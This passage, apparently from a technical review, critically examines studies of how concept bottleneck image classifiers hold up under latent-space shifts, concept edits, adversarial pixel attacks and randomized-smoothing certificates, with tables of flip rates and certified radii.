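But the swaps may have been weak. Kulkarni and colleagues succeeded with only about a tenth of their swaps on StyleGAN2 birds, and they note that the autoencoder is hard to train because it has to satisfy several objectives at once. If most of the five swaps leave no visible trace, the experiment compares 3.15 recorded changes from one method with perhaps one or two visible changes from the other. The 3.15 figure was also read from the concept vector, so nobody knows how many visible changes it represents either.

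The result is reversed on RIVAL-10, where a latent budget of 0.8 changes 8.36 concepts and flips 0.02% of predictions, while five swaps flip 0.72%. This may be because the concept flip rate doesn't measure how far the scores move. A small latent shift is most likely to flip concepts that were already close to their thresholds, such as a pair of scores that goes from (0.1, 0.0) to (0.0, 0.1). A random swap can turn (2.1, −0.4) into (−0.4, 2.1), yet both count as one concept change. If so, latent changes should do less damage per concept, as they do on RIVAL-10, and something else must outweigh this effect on the birds.

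The averages also can't show whether latent shifts flip predictions without changing any listed concept. At ε = 0.05, an average of 0.40 concepts change per shift, so at least 60% of shifts change none. The standard classifier's prediction flips after 27.1% of shifts, and anywhere from none to all of those flips could come from shifts that also changed a concept. Calculating the flip rate separately for shifts that changed a concept and shifts that didn't would answer the question, and the experiment already records the necessary data.

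#### Movement of the classifier's own concepts

The flip rate tracks decision function sensitivity more closely than it tracks the number of changed concepts. Across the nine bird results, the concept bottleneck model's flip rate rises almost without exception as sensitivity increases, from 31.4% at a sensitivity of 1.28 to 93.2% at 4.84. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that instability in the model's concept vector explains its changed predictions better than the number of changed concepts does.

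The relationship is real but not very surprising, because the concept bottleneck model computes its class only from this vector, so a prediction can't flip unless the vector moves. The measure also isn't comparable across tasks. A movement of 3.26 goes with a flip rate of 76.6% on the birds, while a movement of 3.14 goes with a rate of 0.73% on RIVAL-10. Under ten swaps, the bird model's movement of 4.46 accompanied a changed prediction in nine cases out of ten, so it is hard to agree with the paper that the model's concepts are comparatively stable.

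#### What does the latent budget measure?

The paper defines ε as the maximum length of the shift, but another of its tests casts doubt on that definition. That test compares the ResNet with a third classifier and adds Gaussian noise to every number in the latent code. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 flips 23.99% of the ResNet's predictions, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 flips 39.21%. These rates are close to the 27.1% and 42.2% in the table for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1.

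A noise level and a length should not give such similar results. StyleGAN codes usually have 512 numbers, so noise of 0.05 on each number produces a shift with a length of about 0.05 × √512, or 1.13. That is longer than the largest budget in the table, which flips more than 90% of predictions.

The two tests' results for concept swaps agree, though they need not match exactly because the tests used different pictures and different numbers of concepts. The later test swaps each of ten concepts with a probability of 10% or 20%. Adjusted for the varying number of swaps, the rates in the main table predict flip rates of roughly 33% and 51%. The measured rates are 33.97% and 54.31%.

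In the main table, ε is most likely the noise level for each coordinate of the latent code, not a limit on the length of the whole shift. A "budget of 0.5" would then be a shift of length about 11, half the typical length of a StyleGAN code. A shift that large could plausibly turn one bird into another. The comparison between the two classifiers would still hold, since both faced the same shifts, but the large flip rates on the birds would not show that tiny latent shifts are dangerous.

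### Searching for the worst change

Zhang and colleagues also attacked the bird pictures with APGD-CE, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, searching for harmful changes to either the latent code or the generator's concept vector.

| Space searched | Budget | Standard classifier's accuracy | Concept bottleneck model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent code | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent code | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
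| Concept vector | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Concept vector | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The concept bottleneck model changed its answer slightly more often under random noise, but it kept more correct answers when an attacker searched latent space for the worst shift. This can happen when a classifier's predictions are less stable on average but very sensitive to shifts in fewer directions.

The difference could also come from how the attack searches. It relies on the gradient of one error function, which can be very weak when the classifier is highly confident. Zhang and colleagues call the attack a practical stress test rather than a head-to-head comparison. Using the full set of four attacks, or an attack designed for each classifier, might narrow the gap.

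The concept-space search must have moved the concept scores by small continuous amounts, because a swap is all or nothing and a budget of 0.03 would not allow even one. The concept-space results therefore do not test concept edits. The paper does not state which norm limits the changes. If the limit applies to each score separately, the pair (2.1, −0.4) can become (2.07, −0.37), which still means that the concept is present. Only a concept whose two scores are less than 0.06 apart could change state. This attack is closer to a latent shift applied halfway through the generator than to a concept edit such as painting a wing blue.

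Zhang and colleagues conclude that concept bottleneck models are more vulnerable to attacks in concept space, partly because they offer attackers a new point of access. That explanation doesn't fit the experiment, because the attacker changed the generator's concept vector, which exists whichever classifier is being tested, and not the concept layer inside the concept bottleneck model.

The gap at a budget of 0.03 is also small. Every figure is a whole or half percentage, which suggests a test set of 200 pictures. If so, 44% and 41% would be 88 and 82 correct answers, and chance could easily produce a difference of six. The gap of 23 pictures at 0.01 is less likely to be due to chance.

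The researchers repeated the attacks on smoothed versions of both classifiers, which take a vote over many randomly altered copies of each input. Smoothing raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 14.5 points and left the rankings unchanged. But in concept space, it lowered accuracy on unattacked inputs to 88.5% for the standard classifier and 82.5% for the concept bottleneck model. The paper's certified radii come from the same voting method.

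A worst-case test of concept edits would have been feasible. With 15 concepts, there are 4,944 ways to swap at most five. Trying them all on 200 pictures takes 988,800 generated images, about two and a half times the 400,000 latent perturbations that the paper reports for a single latent budget. The result for each picture would be exact and wouldn't depend on the quality of a search method. The standard classifier would probably also look much less robust than it does in the random test. An attacker needs only one harmful swap, and if 42.7% of single random swaps flip the classifier's prediction, an average picture has about six harmful swaps among its 15.

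### Similar classes and longer lists of concepts

RIVAL-10 is too easy to show a difference between the two classifiers, so Zhang and colleagues made it harder by adding five or ten ImageNet classes. They used a language model to pick classes that were either similar or dissimilar to the original ten, and kept the same 18 concepts. The table gives the results for random latent shifts with ε = 0.5.

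| Classes added to the original ten | Concepts changed | Standard classifier flips | Concept bottleneck model flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.09 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Five dissimilar | 9.83 | 1.03% | 0.53% |
| Ten dissimilar | 6.89 | 0.59% | 0.81% |
| Five similar | 7.17 | 11.71% | 8.34% |
| Ten similar | 2.42 | 9.91% | 7.37% |

The similarity of the added classes matters more than their number. Adding ten dissimilar classes barely affects either classifier, while adding five similar ones flips roughly a tenth of predictions. Concept edits show the same effect. One swap flips none of the standard classifier's predictions on the original task, but it flips 11.07% when five similar classes are present.

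However, the tasks differed in more than their additional classes. The number of changed concepts comes from the generator and doesn't depend on either classifier. Since it varies from 2.42 to 9.83 at the same latent budget, the generated pictures or the autoencoder must also differ between tasks. This difference doesn't account for the effect of similarity, because the task with ten similar classes has the fewest changed concepts and nearly the most changed predictions, but it makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

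When classes are similar, the concept bottleneck model is more stable than the standard classifier. It also flips fewer predictions after swaps (10.48% versus 13.76% with five similar classes and five swaps). The researchers conclude that concept bottlenecks are particularly useful when classes resemble each other, as long as developers choose the concepts carefully.

The CUB results don't fit that conclusion well. The dataset's 200 bird species are very similar to one another, yet the concept bottleneck model was less stable on them at every budget. Perhaps 15 concepts capture too little about 200 species, but the experiment doesn't test this.

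Changing the backbone also reverses the ranking. On the task with ten similar classes and the same latent budget of 0.5, the concept bottleneck model flipped 7.37% of its predictions with ResNet-50, and the standard classifier flipped 9.91%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the tests with DenseNet-161, another standard network, the figures were 12.24% and 9.07%. Only the backbone differed, so neither network's result supports a general rule about similar classes. The paper, however, presents the DenseNet results as evidence that the effect of a concept bottleneck depends on the task and isn't specific to one backbone.

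#### Adding concepts

In another test, the researchers kept the ten original classes and used a language model's suggestions to lengthen the list of concepts from 18 to 27 and then 36. Latent shifts still flipped almost nothing. Under ten swaps, the flip rates were as follows.

| Concepts in the list | Standard classifier flips | Concept bottleneck model flips |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5.79% | 5.74% |
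| 27 | 9.42% | 9.29% |
| 36 | 2.65% | 3.11% |

The differences between the two classifiers are too small to need the explanation Zhang and colleagues offer. With 27 concepts, the gap is 0.13 points, and each rate varied by nearly a full point from one set of pictures to another. They suggest that with 27 concepts, some swaps affected redundant concepts that the concept bottleneck model hardly used, while the larger list added correlated concepts that made the model less stable.

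The differences between the rows are much larger, and they appear in both columns. The standard classifier has no concept layer, so lengthening the concept list can't have altered how it works. Its flip rate rose from 5.79% to 9.42% and then fell to 2.65% because the test had changed. Ten swaps are 56% of a list of 18 concepts but 28% of a list of 36, and the generator needs an autoencoder that covers the new concepts. The experiment therefore shows that the vocabulary affects how severe a concept test is, but it doesn't show how many concepts a classifier should use.

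### A classifier that compares parts

The same test works on classifiers with quite different designs because it needs only a finished picture and a label. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with PixPNet, which classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with prototypes, the typical parts it learned during training. These prototypes don't have to correspond to the generator's concepts.

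For this test, they used 400 pictures on which PixPNet and the ResNet agreed, along with a generator that had ten concepts.

| Random change | ResNet flips | PixPNet flips |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise, standard deviation 0.05 | 23.99% | 28.71% |
| Latent noise, standard deviation 0.10 | 39.21% | 44.03% |
| Each concept flips with probability 10% | 33.97% | 36.58% |
| Each concept flips with probability 20% | 54.31% | 57.40% |

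PixPNet was slightly less stable in every case. The gaps are about the same size as those between the ResNet and the concept bottleneck model on the birds. These figures can't show whether PixPNet or the concept bottleneck model is more stable, because the two agreement sets contain different pictures.

### How much weight can the differences bear?

The researchers tested whether the gaps between the ResNet and its concept bottleneck counterpart under random changes were larger than chance would explain. Only one of the nine gaps remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The correction is needed because nine tests have a fair chance of showing at least one difference where none exists. All nine gaps on the bird images are in the same direction, but the same images contributed to all of them, so they are not independent evidence.

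Even the corrected test is probably too lenient. It treats the five sets of 200 pictures as independent, but the sets may overlap. The paper gives the size of the pool they came from as 400 in one place and 1,000 in another. If it was 400, any two sets would share about 100 pictures on average. The results would then vary less from set to set than they would with new pictures, which would make a difference look more certain than it is. The variation between sets also doesn't show how much the gap would change if someone retrained the classifiers.

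The effect of class similarity is much better supported than any ranking of the two classifiers. It appears in both classifiers and both kinds of test, and is many times larger than the variation between sets. The latent attack on the birds also produced a large gap in favour of the concept bottleneck model, but that result came from one dataset, one backbone and one attack method.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all their inputs came from a generator and that results may differ for real images. They tested only concept bottleneck models with a concept layer added to a frozen backbone, so models that learn concepts and classes together may behave differently. They do not propose their tests as a replacement for pixel tests.

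### Rules for a repeat

The basic design is worth keeping, but a repeat should make some parts of it stricter:

- Use one frozen generator for all the classifiers, and compare each altered picture with the unaltered picture from the same generator, with its autoencoder in place.
- Keep the shared backbone within each pair of classifiers, but test several backbones and train each classifier more than once.
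- Keep the agreement rule. Report how many pictures it discards and how confident each classifier was about the rest.
- State the norm that limits a latent shift, the number of values in the code and the typical length of a code.
- Count the concepts that change in the finished picture, and compare the two kinds of change at equal counts. Report separately on latent shifts that change no listed concept.
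- For the worst concept edit, try every permitted combination of swaps when the list is short enough. A gradient search over concept scores is a different test and needs its own name.
- When varying a classifier's list of concepts, leave the generator and its edits unchanged.
- Draw sets of pictures that don't overlap, and decide which differences to test before looking at the results.

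## What can be guaranteed about latent shifts and concept edits?

A random test covers only the changes it samples, and an attack may fail just because its search was poor. Zhang and colleagues therefore also computed certified radii for their classifiers using randomized smoothing. This method works on latent codes and lists of concepts as well as on pixels, but its guarantee applies to a modified classifier, not to the original.

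### A vote over noisy copies

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a smoothed classifier from any base classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent answer. A small shift of the input can't overturn a clear majority, because the noisy copies of the shifted input are spread over nearly the same region as those of the original.

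Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each number in the input, p_A the winning class's share of the votes and p_B the runner-up's share. The winner stays the same under every shift shorter than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.05 × (2.326 + 2.326), or about 0.233.

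The proof uses the worst case, which is the base classifier with these vote shares that would be easiest to overturn. With two classes, that classifier divides the space with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. If 1% of the noisy copies fall beyond that boundary, the input is 0.233 away from it. A shift of 0.233 moves the input onto the boundary, where the vote is tied, and any shorter shift leaves the winner with a majority. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone can't justify a larger radius.

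The proof assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it still holds when the base classifier is a generator followed by an image classifier. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the latent code z, generate an image from each noisy code, and take the classifier's most common prediction. The certified radius is then a distance in latent space.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so a tester estimates them from a sample and puts cautious bounds on them. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen confidence (95% in the study by Zhang and colleagues), and the procedure abstains when the leading class's margin is too small. The base classifier has no guarantee and may still misclassify the picture at z or at a code very close to it. The smoothed classifier takes a latent code as its input, so anyone starting from a photograph must first find a code for it. Zhang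 and colleagues use smoothing mainly to compare classifiers, not as a defence.

Even for pixel perturbations, smoothing takes a lot of computation and certifies few images at large radii. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at an L2 radius of 0.5 and, with a different noise level, for 12% at a radius of 3. The two smoothed classifiers were 67% and 44% accurate on unchanged images. Each certificate required 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds.

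### A vote over random concept switches

For discrete inputs, *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) replaces the Gaussian noise with random switches of the input values. Zhang and colleagues apply this to concepts, switching each one independently with probability ρ. The generator makes a picture from each resulting description, the classifier labels each picture, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

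Suppose a red-winged bird could belong to either of two species, and ρ = 0.1. The wing is red in 90% of the random descriptions and not red in 10%. If an attacker changes the wing to not red before the vote, these percentages swap. The other concepts vary as before, so each description without a red wing becomes nine times as likely.

In the worst case, all the votes against the winner came from descriptions without a red wing. If the losing species had a share q of the votes, it now has 9q. The winner keeps its majority as long as 9q is below 50%, which means that q must be below 5.6% and the winner's original share must be above 94.4%. For any ρ below one half, the winner's share p must satisfy

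p > 1 − ρ / (2(1 − ρ)).

At ρ = 0.2, the descriptions become only four times as likely, so the winner needs 87.5%. With two edits, a description with both concepts switched becomes 81 times as likely at ρ = 0.1 and 16 times as likely at ρ = 0.2, which raises the required shares to 99.4% and 96.9%.

A larger ρ lowers these thresholds, but it also makes the pictures more varied, which usually reduces the winning class's share of the votes. The same thresholds are sufficient with more than two classes, and a smaller share is sometimes enough if the other votes are spread over several classes.

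The theorem in Zhang and colleagues' main text covers any concept vector that differs in at most a given number of on-off states. The proof supports only the narrower claim in the paper's appendix, which covers swapping the "present" and "absent" scores while leaving the rest of the generator's concept vector unchanged. The proof does not extend to the broader theorem because two vectors can have the same states but different scores, and so produce different pictures.

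### Results for the birds

The table gives the results for latent noise on CUB. Accuracy is the share of pictures for which the vote returns the reference label, with abstentions counted as errors. The radius is an average over the correct answers.

| Noise σ | Standard classifier: accuracy | Standard classifier: radius | Concept bottleneck model: accuracy | Concept bottleneck model: radius | PixPNet: accuracy | PixPNet: radius |
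|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 96.2% | 0.0228 | 97.4% | 0.0215 | 95.0% | 0.0199 |
| 0.05 | 88.4% | 0.0747 | 84.9% | 0.0672 | 88.9% | 0.0553 |
| 0.10 | 81.7% | 0.1034 | 77.2% | 0.0918 | 82.9% | 0.0682 |
| 0.30 | 62.4% | 0.1263 | 57.1% | 0.1183 | 56.2% | 0.0839 |

The standard classifier has a larger mean radius than the concept bottleneck model at every noise level. This agrees with the flip rates under random shifts, but the agreement adds little evidence because both measures depend on how often random noise changes the answer. PixPNet has the smallest radii, though the comparison is only approximate because its agreement set contains different pictures.

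All the radii are small. Even 0.1263 is less than 1% of the typical length of a 512-dimensional StyleGAN code. The radii can't be compared with the ε values in the random tests, which were probably noise levels rather than lengths.

The paper does not state which norm limits its latent attack, but the certificates help to identify it. With a budget of 0.01, the smoothed standard classifier kept 33.5% accuracy and the smoothed concept bottleneck model kept 47%. If 0.01 had been the maximum length of the shift, the radii in the first row of the table would imply accuracies of at least about 80%. The attack probably limited the change to each number in the latent vector instead, which allows a shift of length up to about 0.23.

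#### Almost no guarantees against a single edit

For concept edits on CUB, the mean certified radius is below 0.01 edits for both classifiers at every ρ tested. Each picture's radius is a whole number, so at most about one correctly classified picture in a hundred has any guarantee. Yet at ρ = 0.1 the vote returns the right label for 95.1% of pictures with the standard classifier and 95.8% with the concept bottleneck model. This gap is possible because a class can win with a modest lead, while a guarantee usually requires more than a 94.4% share of the vote.

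The separate test with ten concepts and PixPNet gives a similar result. Depending on ρ and the classifier, four to seven of the 400 pictures (1.00% to 1.75%) have a correct answer with a guarantee against one edit. At ρ = 0.1, the unsmoothed ResNet kept its answer after only about 66% of the random changes on average, far short of the required share.

A classifier that fails to get certified is not necessarily defective, because the guarantee covers a switch of any concept on the list, including one that separates two species. A classifier that used such a concept properly would change its answer after the switch, and so could not be certified.

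### When a larger radius means nothing

Even if all 1,000 noisy copies of a picture receive the same label, the true share of that label could be slightly below 100%, so the radius is finite. Zhang and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5% and divide it among two bounds per class. With ten classes, each bound gets 0.25%, and the lower bound on that label's share is 0.0025^(1/1000), or 99.40%. The largest possible latent radius is therefore about 2.51σ. Reaching 3σ would take about 4,400 copies, and 4σ about 190,000.

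Many RIVAL-10 results are at this ceiling. With 27 concepts and σ = 0.1, the mean radii are 0.2513 for the standard classifier and 0.2511 for the concept bottleneck model. Radii this close to the ceiling can't be used to rank the two models, because a far more robust classifier would also score 0.2513.

With the original 18 concepts, both classifiers have a radius of 0.2463 at the same noise level. That radius, 2.463σ, is what Cohen and colleagues' formula gives for 1,000 unanimous votes at 99.9% confidence. The two sets of results therefore probably used different confidence settings, so they don't show that a longer list of concepts makes a classifier more robust.

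The concept certificates have ceilings too. In the table below, which is for ρ = 0.1, the ceilings follow from the paper's stated settings.

| Task | Highest possible radius | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIVAL-10, 18 concepts | 2 | 1.834 | 1.822 |
| RIVAL-10, 27 concepts | 2 | 1.449 | 1.451 |
| RIVAL-10, 36 concepts | 2 | 1.657 | 1.615 |
| Five dissimilar classes added | 1 | 0.954 | 0.967 |
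| Five similar classes added | 1 | 0.930 | 0.934 |
| Ten dissimilar classes added | 1 | 0.957 | 0.904 |
| Ten similar classes added | 1 | 0.829 | 0.913 |
| CUB, 15 concepts | 1 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

The certified radius fell from 1.834 to 0.954 when five dissimilar classes were added, but this drop is weak evidence about the classifiers themselves. Even if all 1,000 copies receive the same label, the lower bound on that label's share is 99.40% with ten classes and 99.36% with fifteen. The first is just high enough to certify two edits, and the second is just too low. More samples would have raised both bounds.

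The smoothed accuracies are more informative. With five similar classes, the vote was right for 88.3% of pictures with the standard classifier and 91.3% with the concept bottleneck model. With five dissimilar classes, both scored 100%. Similar classes made the task harder, as in the random tests, and the bottleneck helped a little with this backbone.

#### A rising average and falling accuracy

Averages over correct answers can mislead in another way. These are the ResNet's results in the ten-concept test:

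| Switch probability ρ | Accuracy of the vote | Mean radius over correct answers | All pictures certified against one edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100.00% | 0.0125 | 1.25% |
| 0.10 | 75.25% | 0.0133 | 1.00% |
| 0.20 | 28.75% | 0.0609 | 1.50% |
| 0.30 | 12.50% | 0.2200 | 1.75% |

From ρ = 0.05 to ρ = 0.3, accuracy falls by seven-eighths while the mean radius rises almost eighteenfold, mainly because pictures with a radius of zero drop out of the average. At ρ = 0.05, the average covers all 400 pictures, five of which have a guarantee. At ρ = 0.3, it covers only the 50 pictures that the vote still classifies correctly, seven of which have a guarantee.

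Zhang and colleagues point this out and add the last column, which counts every image. Cohen and colleagues likewise report the share of all test images that a classifier gets right with a certificate of at least a given radius. Such a figure can't improve just because difficult images are left out.

### How much does the proof underestimate?

A smoothing certificate has to hold for every base classifier with the same vote shares, so the certified radius may be much smaller than the true one. Lee and colleagues measured the gap on black-and-white MNIST digits, where an edit flips one pixel. They certified correct answers for 92.1% of digits against one flip and 77.4% against two. By trying every possible flip, they found the true figures for the same smoothed classifier were 95.4% and 92.6%.

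Another experiment used molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features, such as whether a certain chemical substructure is present. These features are much like a list of concepts. The classifier was a decision tree simple enough to calculate the guaranteed probability exactly. The exact value differed from the one given by the general proof by an average of 0.358 for one edit and 0.402 for two. On a scale from 0 to 1, a difference that large can easily determine whether a prediction has a guarantee.

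When the list of concepts is short, testers can try every edit instead of relying on the general proof. Ten concepts have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions, slightly more than the 1,000 random copies that Zhang and colleagues normally draw for one picture. Classifying one picture per description would give the exact radius for the original classifier, with no vote or confidence level. Weighting the results by how likely each description is would also give the exact radius for the smoothed classifier. Smoothing makes more sense for a longer list, such as CUB's 112 concepts, when several edits are allowed.

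### Other routes to a guarantee

#### Transformations with a known strength

*GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022) certifies classifiers against changes such as blur, where a tester chooses the type of change and a number sets its strength. Some changes, such as Gaussian blur, are easy to handle because two in a row amount to a single stronger one. Smoothing can then add noise to the strength of the blur and use Cohen and colleagues' formula. Zoom blur and pixelation don't combine in this way.

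For these, Hao and colleagues train a network to approximate the transformation. The network encodes the image and the transformation's strength separately, adds the two codes and turns the sum into a transformed image. Smoothing then adds noise to both the strength and the sum. If both kinds of noise have the same standard deviation, the certified radius is the usual one divided by a factor M*, which is at least 1 and depends on the network. With M* = 2, the radius of 0.233 from the earlier example would shrink to about 0.116.

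The guarantee depends on how well the network imitates the real transformation. Hao and colleagues bound the effect of imitation errors and consider it negligible in practice. They report better certified accuracy than earlier methods for several kinds of blur and loss of image quality. They call these changes "semantic", but a blur comes in degrees, so it resembles a latent shift along a single direction whose meaning the tester knows and is not a concept edit.

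#### Changes learned from pairs of photographs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the permitted changes from examples. They collect pairs of pictures, such as the same scene under two kinds of lighting, and train a generator that takes a picture x and a code z and returns a changed version of x. The threat model is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

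Here z describes only the change, so a tester can start from a real photograph without searching for its latent code. The pairs also help in choosing ε, because a tester can check whether the budget is large enough to reproduce observed changes, a reference point that ordinary latent shifts lack.

Wong and Kolter prove that if the generator is trained well enough, the set contains a close approximation of each recorded change. They measured the remaining error on held-out examples of three kinds of change, including common corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, such as blur (0.005), and lighting changes (0.006). If 0.005 is a mean squared error on a 0-to-1 scale, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, more than twice the 8/255 budget of the usual pixel test. A classifier could therefore have a guarantee for the generated version of a corruption and still fail on the real one.

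The researchers then applied smoothing to the learned sets and reported certifiably robust models for both the corruptions and the lighting, including models that label the regions of a scene. These guarantees cover the smoothed models against the learned changes.

#### Following a line through the generator

*Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) describes ApproxLine, a method for checking the original classifier without a vote. ApproxLine takes two latent codes for the same face seen from different angles and considers every code on the straight line between them. It aims to prove that the classifier's answer stays the same as the head turns.

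Each layer of these networks either maps a straight line to another straight line or bends it at certain points. The method tracks the resulting chain of segments through the generator and the classifier. If every segment ends up in the region for one class, the guarantee is exact. The method also records each segment's share of the original line. In an example with four segments, the shares are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. If the first three were certain to be classified correctly and the last remained undecided, the classifier would be right for at least 60% of the line.

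Better generators bend the line more often, which can produce too many segments to handle. ApproxLine then encloses groups of small neighbouring segments in boxes, which reduces computation but loosens the bounds. Unlike smoothing, it covers only the chosen line, so its guarantee may not apply to a slight turn of the head combined with a change in lighting.

### Outside the guarantees

Certificates that use a generator don't cover images the generator can't produce. If a bird generator never produces a bird half hidden by a branch, no latent radius covers that case. Real photographs are also outside the guarantee unless the generator reproduces them exactly.

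The certificates also assume that a swap in the concept vector changes the picture as intended. If a faulty decoder ignored the concept scores, every random description would produce the same picture and all the votes would agree. The classifier would then receive the highest possible concept radius without being tested on a single edit. Many swaps in bird generators have failed to produce the requested concept, so even the few bird pictures with a guarantee need a visual check.

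A certificate also does not establish that the guaranteed answer is correct. People read many of the altered handwritten digits differently from the classifier certified on them, and a single concept edit can change which species is the correct answer.

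## Are classifiers that work through readable concepts harder to fool?

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts such as "red wing" and "crest" and uses them to classify a bird as a cardinal, so a user can check the basis for the classification. Researchers disagree about whether this design also makes a classifier harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues tested changes to latent codes and concepts, but most earlier claims on both sides come from experiments with pixels.

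### How to build and train one

The model has a concept predictor r, which turns an image x into a list of concept scores, and a class predictor h, which turns the scores into a class, so the prediction is h(r(x)). A developer can convert almost any image network to this design by resizing an inner layer to have one output per concept and attaching a class predictor to it. The usual training methods need images labeled with both their class and their concepts.

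- In sequential training, the developer first trains r on the concept labels, then leaves it unchanged and trains h on its output. The class labels never influence the concepts.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once. Training minimises the class error plus λ times the sum of the concept errors, so a larger λ gives the concepts more weight.
- A post-hoc model adds a concept layer to a finished network. The concept bottleneck models that Zhang and colleagues tested were of this kind.

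Models trained jointly usually predict classes more accurately and concepts less accurately than models trained sequentially, because reducing the class error can move the concept scores away from their labels.

### A filter or another target?

Rasheed and colleagues argue that a concept layer filters out irrelevant variation. They define a model's vulnerability as the size of the gradient of its output with respect to the pixels. For a concept bottleneck model, the chain rule makes this gradient the product of how fast the concepts change with the pixels and how fast the class scores change with the concepts. They expect this gradient to be smaller than an ordinary network's because the concept layer discards information the concepts don't need.

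The chain rule doesn't show that these classifiers are harder to fool. Rasheed and colleagues note that an ordinary network can be split into two parts, so its gradient is a product too. A concept score can also change sharply with small changes to the image. If faint noise moves "red wing" from 0.9 to 0.1, it doesn't help that r has discarded everything else.

Their second argument uses information theory. They measure the filtered information as the difference between the information about the class in the image alone and in the image and concepts together. But the model computes the concepts from the image, so they add no information and the difference is always zero. The filtering is therefore a hypothesis that needs to be tested experimentally.

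There is also evidence that the concept layer lets through information it should filter out. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes work in which concept scores carried information beyond the concept they were named after, especially under joint training. In other experiments, concept scores depended partly on the background, so a score for "red wing" might depend partly on a branch behind the bird. Models also still gave values for a concept after researchers had masked the part of the picture that showed it.

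The opposing argument is that a concept layer gives attackers a new target. They can falsify the reasons for an answer without changing the answer itself. For example, an attacker could make a model that grades knee X-rays report severe bone spurs while the overall grade stays the same, and a doctor might then treat a problem that doesn't exist. An attacker with access to the classifier's internals also has far fewer numbers to change, perhaps a few hundred concept scores instead of 150,000 pixel values.

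### Changing the reasons but not the answer

*Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models* tested this with L∞-bounded pixel perturbations that had to leave the predicted class unchanged. An erasure attack lowers a concept's score until the model no longer reports the concept as present. An introduction attack does the reverse, and a confounding attack does both at once.

The researchers used 500 randomly chosen test images from each of three datasets: handwritten digits with 12 concepts, the CUB birds with 112, and knee X-rays with ten medical measurements. They skipped images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly. The table gives the share of targeted concepts that the erasure attack removed or, for the X-rays, the share of targeted measurements that changed by more than 2 units. "Hybrid" training trains the concept predictor alone for the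 first half and both parts of the model for the second half. The hardened models also learned to predict the right concepts on perturbed images.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, hardened | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, hardened | 18% | 23% | 1% |

The other attacks also worked on the bird images. Introduction attacks on the three unhardened models added new concepts equal to 30% to 33% of the number originally reported, and at least 92% of the original concepts remained. Of all the concepts reported before or after a confounding attack, only 20% to 25% were reported both times.

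Some erasures may count only because the criterion is lenient. For digits and birds, a concept counts as present if its score is at least 0.5, so a fall from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as an erasure, even though it would hardly affect the class predictor's output. Ten of the 12 digit concepts are for which digit the picture shows, so an attack could make a model mark the concept for 7 as absent while still classifying the picture as a 7. In that case, the class can't depend only on whether each concept is present or absent.

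The researchers conclude that joint training makes concepts easier to disturb, perhaps because the concepts pick up accidental correlations with the class. The erasure results fit this conclusion, but the confounding results on the X-rays don't. There, the attack moved concept values by an average of 1.06 in the sequential model and only 0.57 in the joint one. The hardened hybrid model wasn't always the best either. On the birds, introduction attacks added 23% to its concepts, compared with 13% for the hardened joint model.

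These experiments tested only concept bottleneck models. They show that attackers can falsify concepts, but not whether it would have been easier or harder to cause a standard classifier to choose the wrong class.

### Keeping the right class

Rasheed and colleagues compared concept bottleneck models with standard convolutional networks by attacking both with full knowledge of each model and measuring how often the predicted class was still correct. One of the three attacks was the usual gradient search within a limit on pixel changes. The other two, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, search for the smallest change that alters the predicted class.

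Zhang and colleagues report that concept bottleneck models kept higher accuracy than standard networks under "weak to moderate attacks", particularly after sequential training. Training on attacked images generally helped both designs, though by different amounts.

That qualification matters because all three attacks follow gradients, and a concept layer can weaken gradients without making the predicted class harder to change. Many concept predictors use a sigmoid to keep their scores between 0 and 1, and its curve is nearly flat at both ends. At a score of 0.999, the slope is about 250 times smaller than at 0.5. Gradients therefore give an attack little information about how to change concepts with scores near 0 or 1, even if a larger pixel change could overturn them. This could explain an advantage that appears only against weaker attacks, but so could real robustness that has a limit.

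An attack can change the concepts a model predicts without changing the class, or change the class without changing the concepts. Suppose a model calls a bird a cardinal if its scores for "red wing", "crest" and "cone-shaped bill" add up to more than 2.1.

- One picture has scores of 0.55, 0.95 and 0.90, which add up to 2.40. An attack lowers "red wing" to 0.45. The model no longer reports a red wing, but the total is 2.30 and the bird is still a cardinal.
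- Another picture has a score of 0.75 for each concept, or 2.25 in total. An attack lowers each score to 0.65. The model still reports all three concepts, but the total is now 1.95 and the bird is no longer a cardinal.

A test that counts changed concepts would find a failure only in the first picture, and a test that counts changed classes would find one only in the second.

### A defence with impossible distances

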